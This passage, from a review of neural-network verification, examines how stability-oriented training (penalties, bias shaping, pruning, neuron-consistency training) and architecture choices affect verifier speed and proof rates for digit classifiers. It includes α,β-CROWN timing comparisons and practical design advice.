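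Part of that last speedup may come from less robust networks. On digits at a perturbation of 5 brightness steps, the solver found counterexamples for 13 of 100 images on the network with zeros and the sparsity penalty, and for 43 after Narodytska and colleagues added the stability penalty. A search that ends with a counterexample can be short, so the change would look like an improvement if judged by solving time alone.

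A general-purpose integer programming solver also failed on most problems without these changes. It did better with them, although the SAT solver remained faster. Both results are weak evidence about ReLU networks, which have no counters to shorten, but Tjeng and colleagues found that sparse weights also helped with their one-layer ReLU digit classifier.

### Gains from training alone

Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Verification*, measured how much training can achieve on fixed designs. They combined three ways of making neurons stable with six ways of estimating which neurons are unstable, and tested the resulting 18 methods on three architectures with three verifiers. The three ways of making neurons stable are:

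- a penalty of −tanh(1 + l·u) for each neuron, which is close to 1 for a clearly unstable neuron and close to −1 for a clearly stable one
- bias shaping, which shifts the bias of a neuron whose range barely crosses zero
- stable pruning, which removes such neurons and lets further training compensate

For a neuron with a range of −0.2 to 2.2, the penalty is −tanh(0.56) ≈ −0.51, so gradient descent can still lower it by moving the range. Bias shaping could add 0.2 to the bias, making the range 0 to 2.4 and the neuron always on. Stable pruning would remove the neuron and make the layer narrower, so it also changes the architecture slightly.

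Verifiers solved up to five times as many problems and ran up to 14 times faster, without lower test accuracy or longer training. Accepting a modest loss of accuracy brought larger gains. These figures are the best from many combinations of method, verifier and network, so a typical gain is smaller. The best gains are as large as the speedups from removing layers of DAVE-2 or switching to parametric ReLUs, though each experiment started from a different baseline.

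In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train neurons to keep the same state when the input changes slightly. During training, they search near each image for the altered image that changes the neurons' behaviour most, and reward similarity between the neuron inputs that the two images produce in each layer. Training is simpler because the method needs no proven bounds.

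The method's similarity measure is only a rough guide to stability. It compares the direction of two vectors, so (2, 0.1) and (2, −0.1) score 0.995 out of 1 even though the second neuron is active in the first vector and inactive in the second. Still, the method increased the share of stable neurons in most tests, and verification was up to 4.5 times faster than on networks trained with the other methods.

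Accuracy on digits fell only slightly. The three networks reached 98.8% to 99.0%, compared with 99.0% to 99.1% for TRADES, a common form of adversarial training. Accuracy could fall further when the new loss was added to another form of adversarial training, named after Madry. One of the smaller networks lost 5.7 percentage points this way. At a radius of 0.1, its share of proved properties also fell by 11.2 points, even though more of its neurons were stable.

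### Does the ranking of architectures survive?

Liu and colleagues trained each of three digit classifiers in four ways, so we can check whether the fastest architecture to verify depends on the training method. M1 and M2 have about 160,000 and 170,000 parameters, and M3 has 1.9 million. The table gives the mean time per property for α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 120 seconds.

| Training | M1, radius 0.1 | M2, radius 0.1 | M3, radius 0.1 | M1, radius 0.2 | M2, radius 0.2 | M3, radius 0.2 |
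|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 3.6 s | 3.7 s | 9.2 s | 13.7 s | 20.8 s | 111.8 s |
| Madry | 4.7 s | 5.2 s | 19.0 s | 12.8 s | 30.2 s | 113.0 s |
| Stability penalty | 4.0 s | 3.6 s | 20.6 s | 28.0 s | 39.1 s | 113.1 s |
| Neuron consistency | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | 4.0 s | 7.3 s | 8.7 s | 68.4 s |

In this experiment, the networks' ranking by verification time was mostly the same across training methods and radii. M3 was the slowest in every case. M1 and M2 were in the same order in seven of eight cases and differed by only 0.4 seconds in the eighth.

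The size of the differences between networks depended on the training method. At a radius of 0.1, M3 took about five times as long to verify as M1 with the stability penalty, but only a third longer with consistency training. M3 with consistency training was also faster to verify than M1 with Madry's method, so the training method could affect verification time more than a twelvefold difference in parameters. At a radius of 0.2, M3 remained slower than both smaller networks however they had been trained, but consistency training still raised the share of properties that α,β-CROWN proved on M3 from at most 2.3% to 46.3%.

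The ranking of training methods is less dependable. The stability penalty used in these tests made verification much faster in the 2018 experiment mentioned earlier. Here it left only 25% of M1's neurons stable at a radius of 0.2, compared with 66% after Madry's adversarial training. Liu and colleagues point out that the penalty relies on bounds for one radius and can lose its effect at another. But all the networks were trained for a radius of 0.3, and even at that radius only 2.4% of M1's neurons were stable with the penalty. The strength of the penalty may matter more than the radius.

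All these times come from one verifier, and the ranking of designs can change with a different one. On the TwinStream networks, for example, extra layers slowed two verifiers and sped up a third. Shriver and colleagues also expect the best refactored design to vary between verifiers, and they recommend trying several designs and several verifiers. Verification can also fail for reasons unrelated to a design's difficulty. Neurify returned an error on the version of DAVE-2 without dense layers because it was not built to handle such a network.

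*Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* made verification problems harder without changing the function the network computes, so a verifier's time on a design depends partly on how the network is written.

### Options for a designer

A designer can start with changes that don't reduce accuracy, such as removing stable neurons. Zhong and colleagues did this in 2023 and made α,β-CROWN 1.3 to 2.5 times faster. A proof for the reduced network also holds for the original network in the region being verified, so the method works even for someone who cannot retrain the network. Folding batch normalization into the weights also preserves accuracy.

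If retraining is possible, training the existing design for stability is a reasonable next step. On digit images, this can lower accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point. The loss may be larger on harder images; on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues had to tune every method separately to compare networks of equal accuracy. The training should use the radius at which the designer wants to prove robustness. With certified training, a wider network may also recover some accuracy, though it can take longer to verify.

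Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, instead modify the weights after training. They report that the modified network makes predictions comparable to the original's and that more of its properties were proved. Liu and colleagues warn that the optimisation takes a lot of computation and may not scale to large networks. The result is again a new network that needs its own accuracy test and proof.

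Changes to the architecture make the most sense before the first full training run. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling or a larger stride avoids the extra cases that max-pooling creates, and loses only a little accuracy on simple tasks. To choose the number of layers, a designer can briefly train a few candidates, starting with one that has about half the planned number, and run the intended verifier on a sample of the real properties. Each candidate needs more than one training run, because results can vary with the initial weights. The designer should also count proofs, counterexamples and timeouts separately, so that a design isn't chosen merely because counterexamples to it are easy to find.
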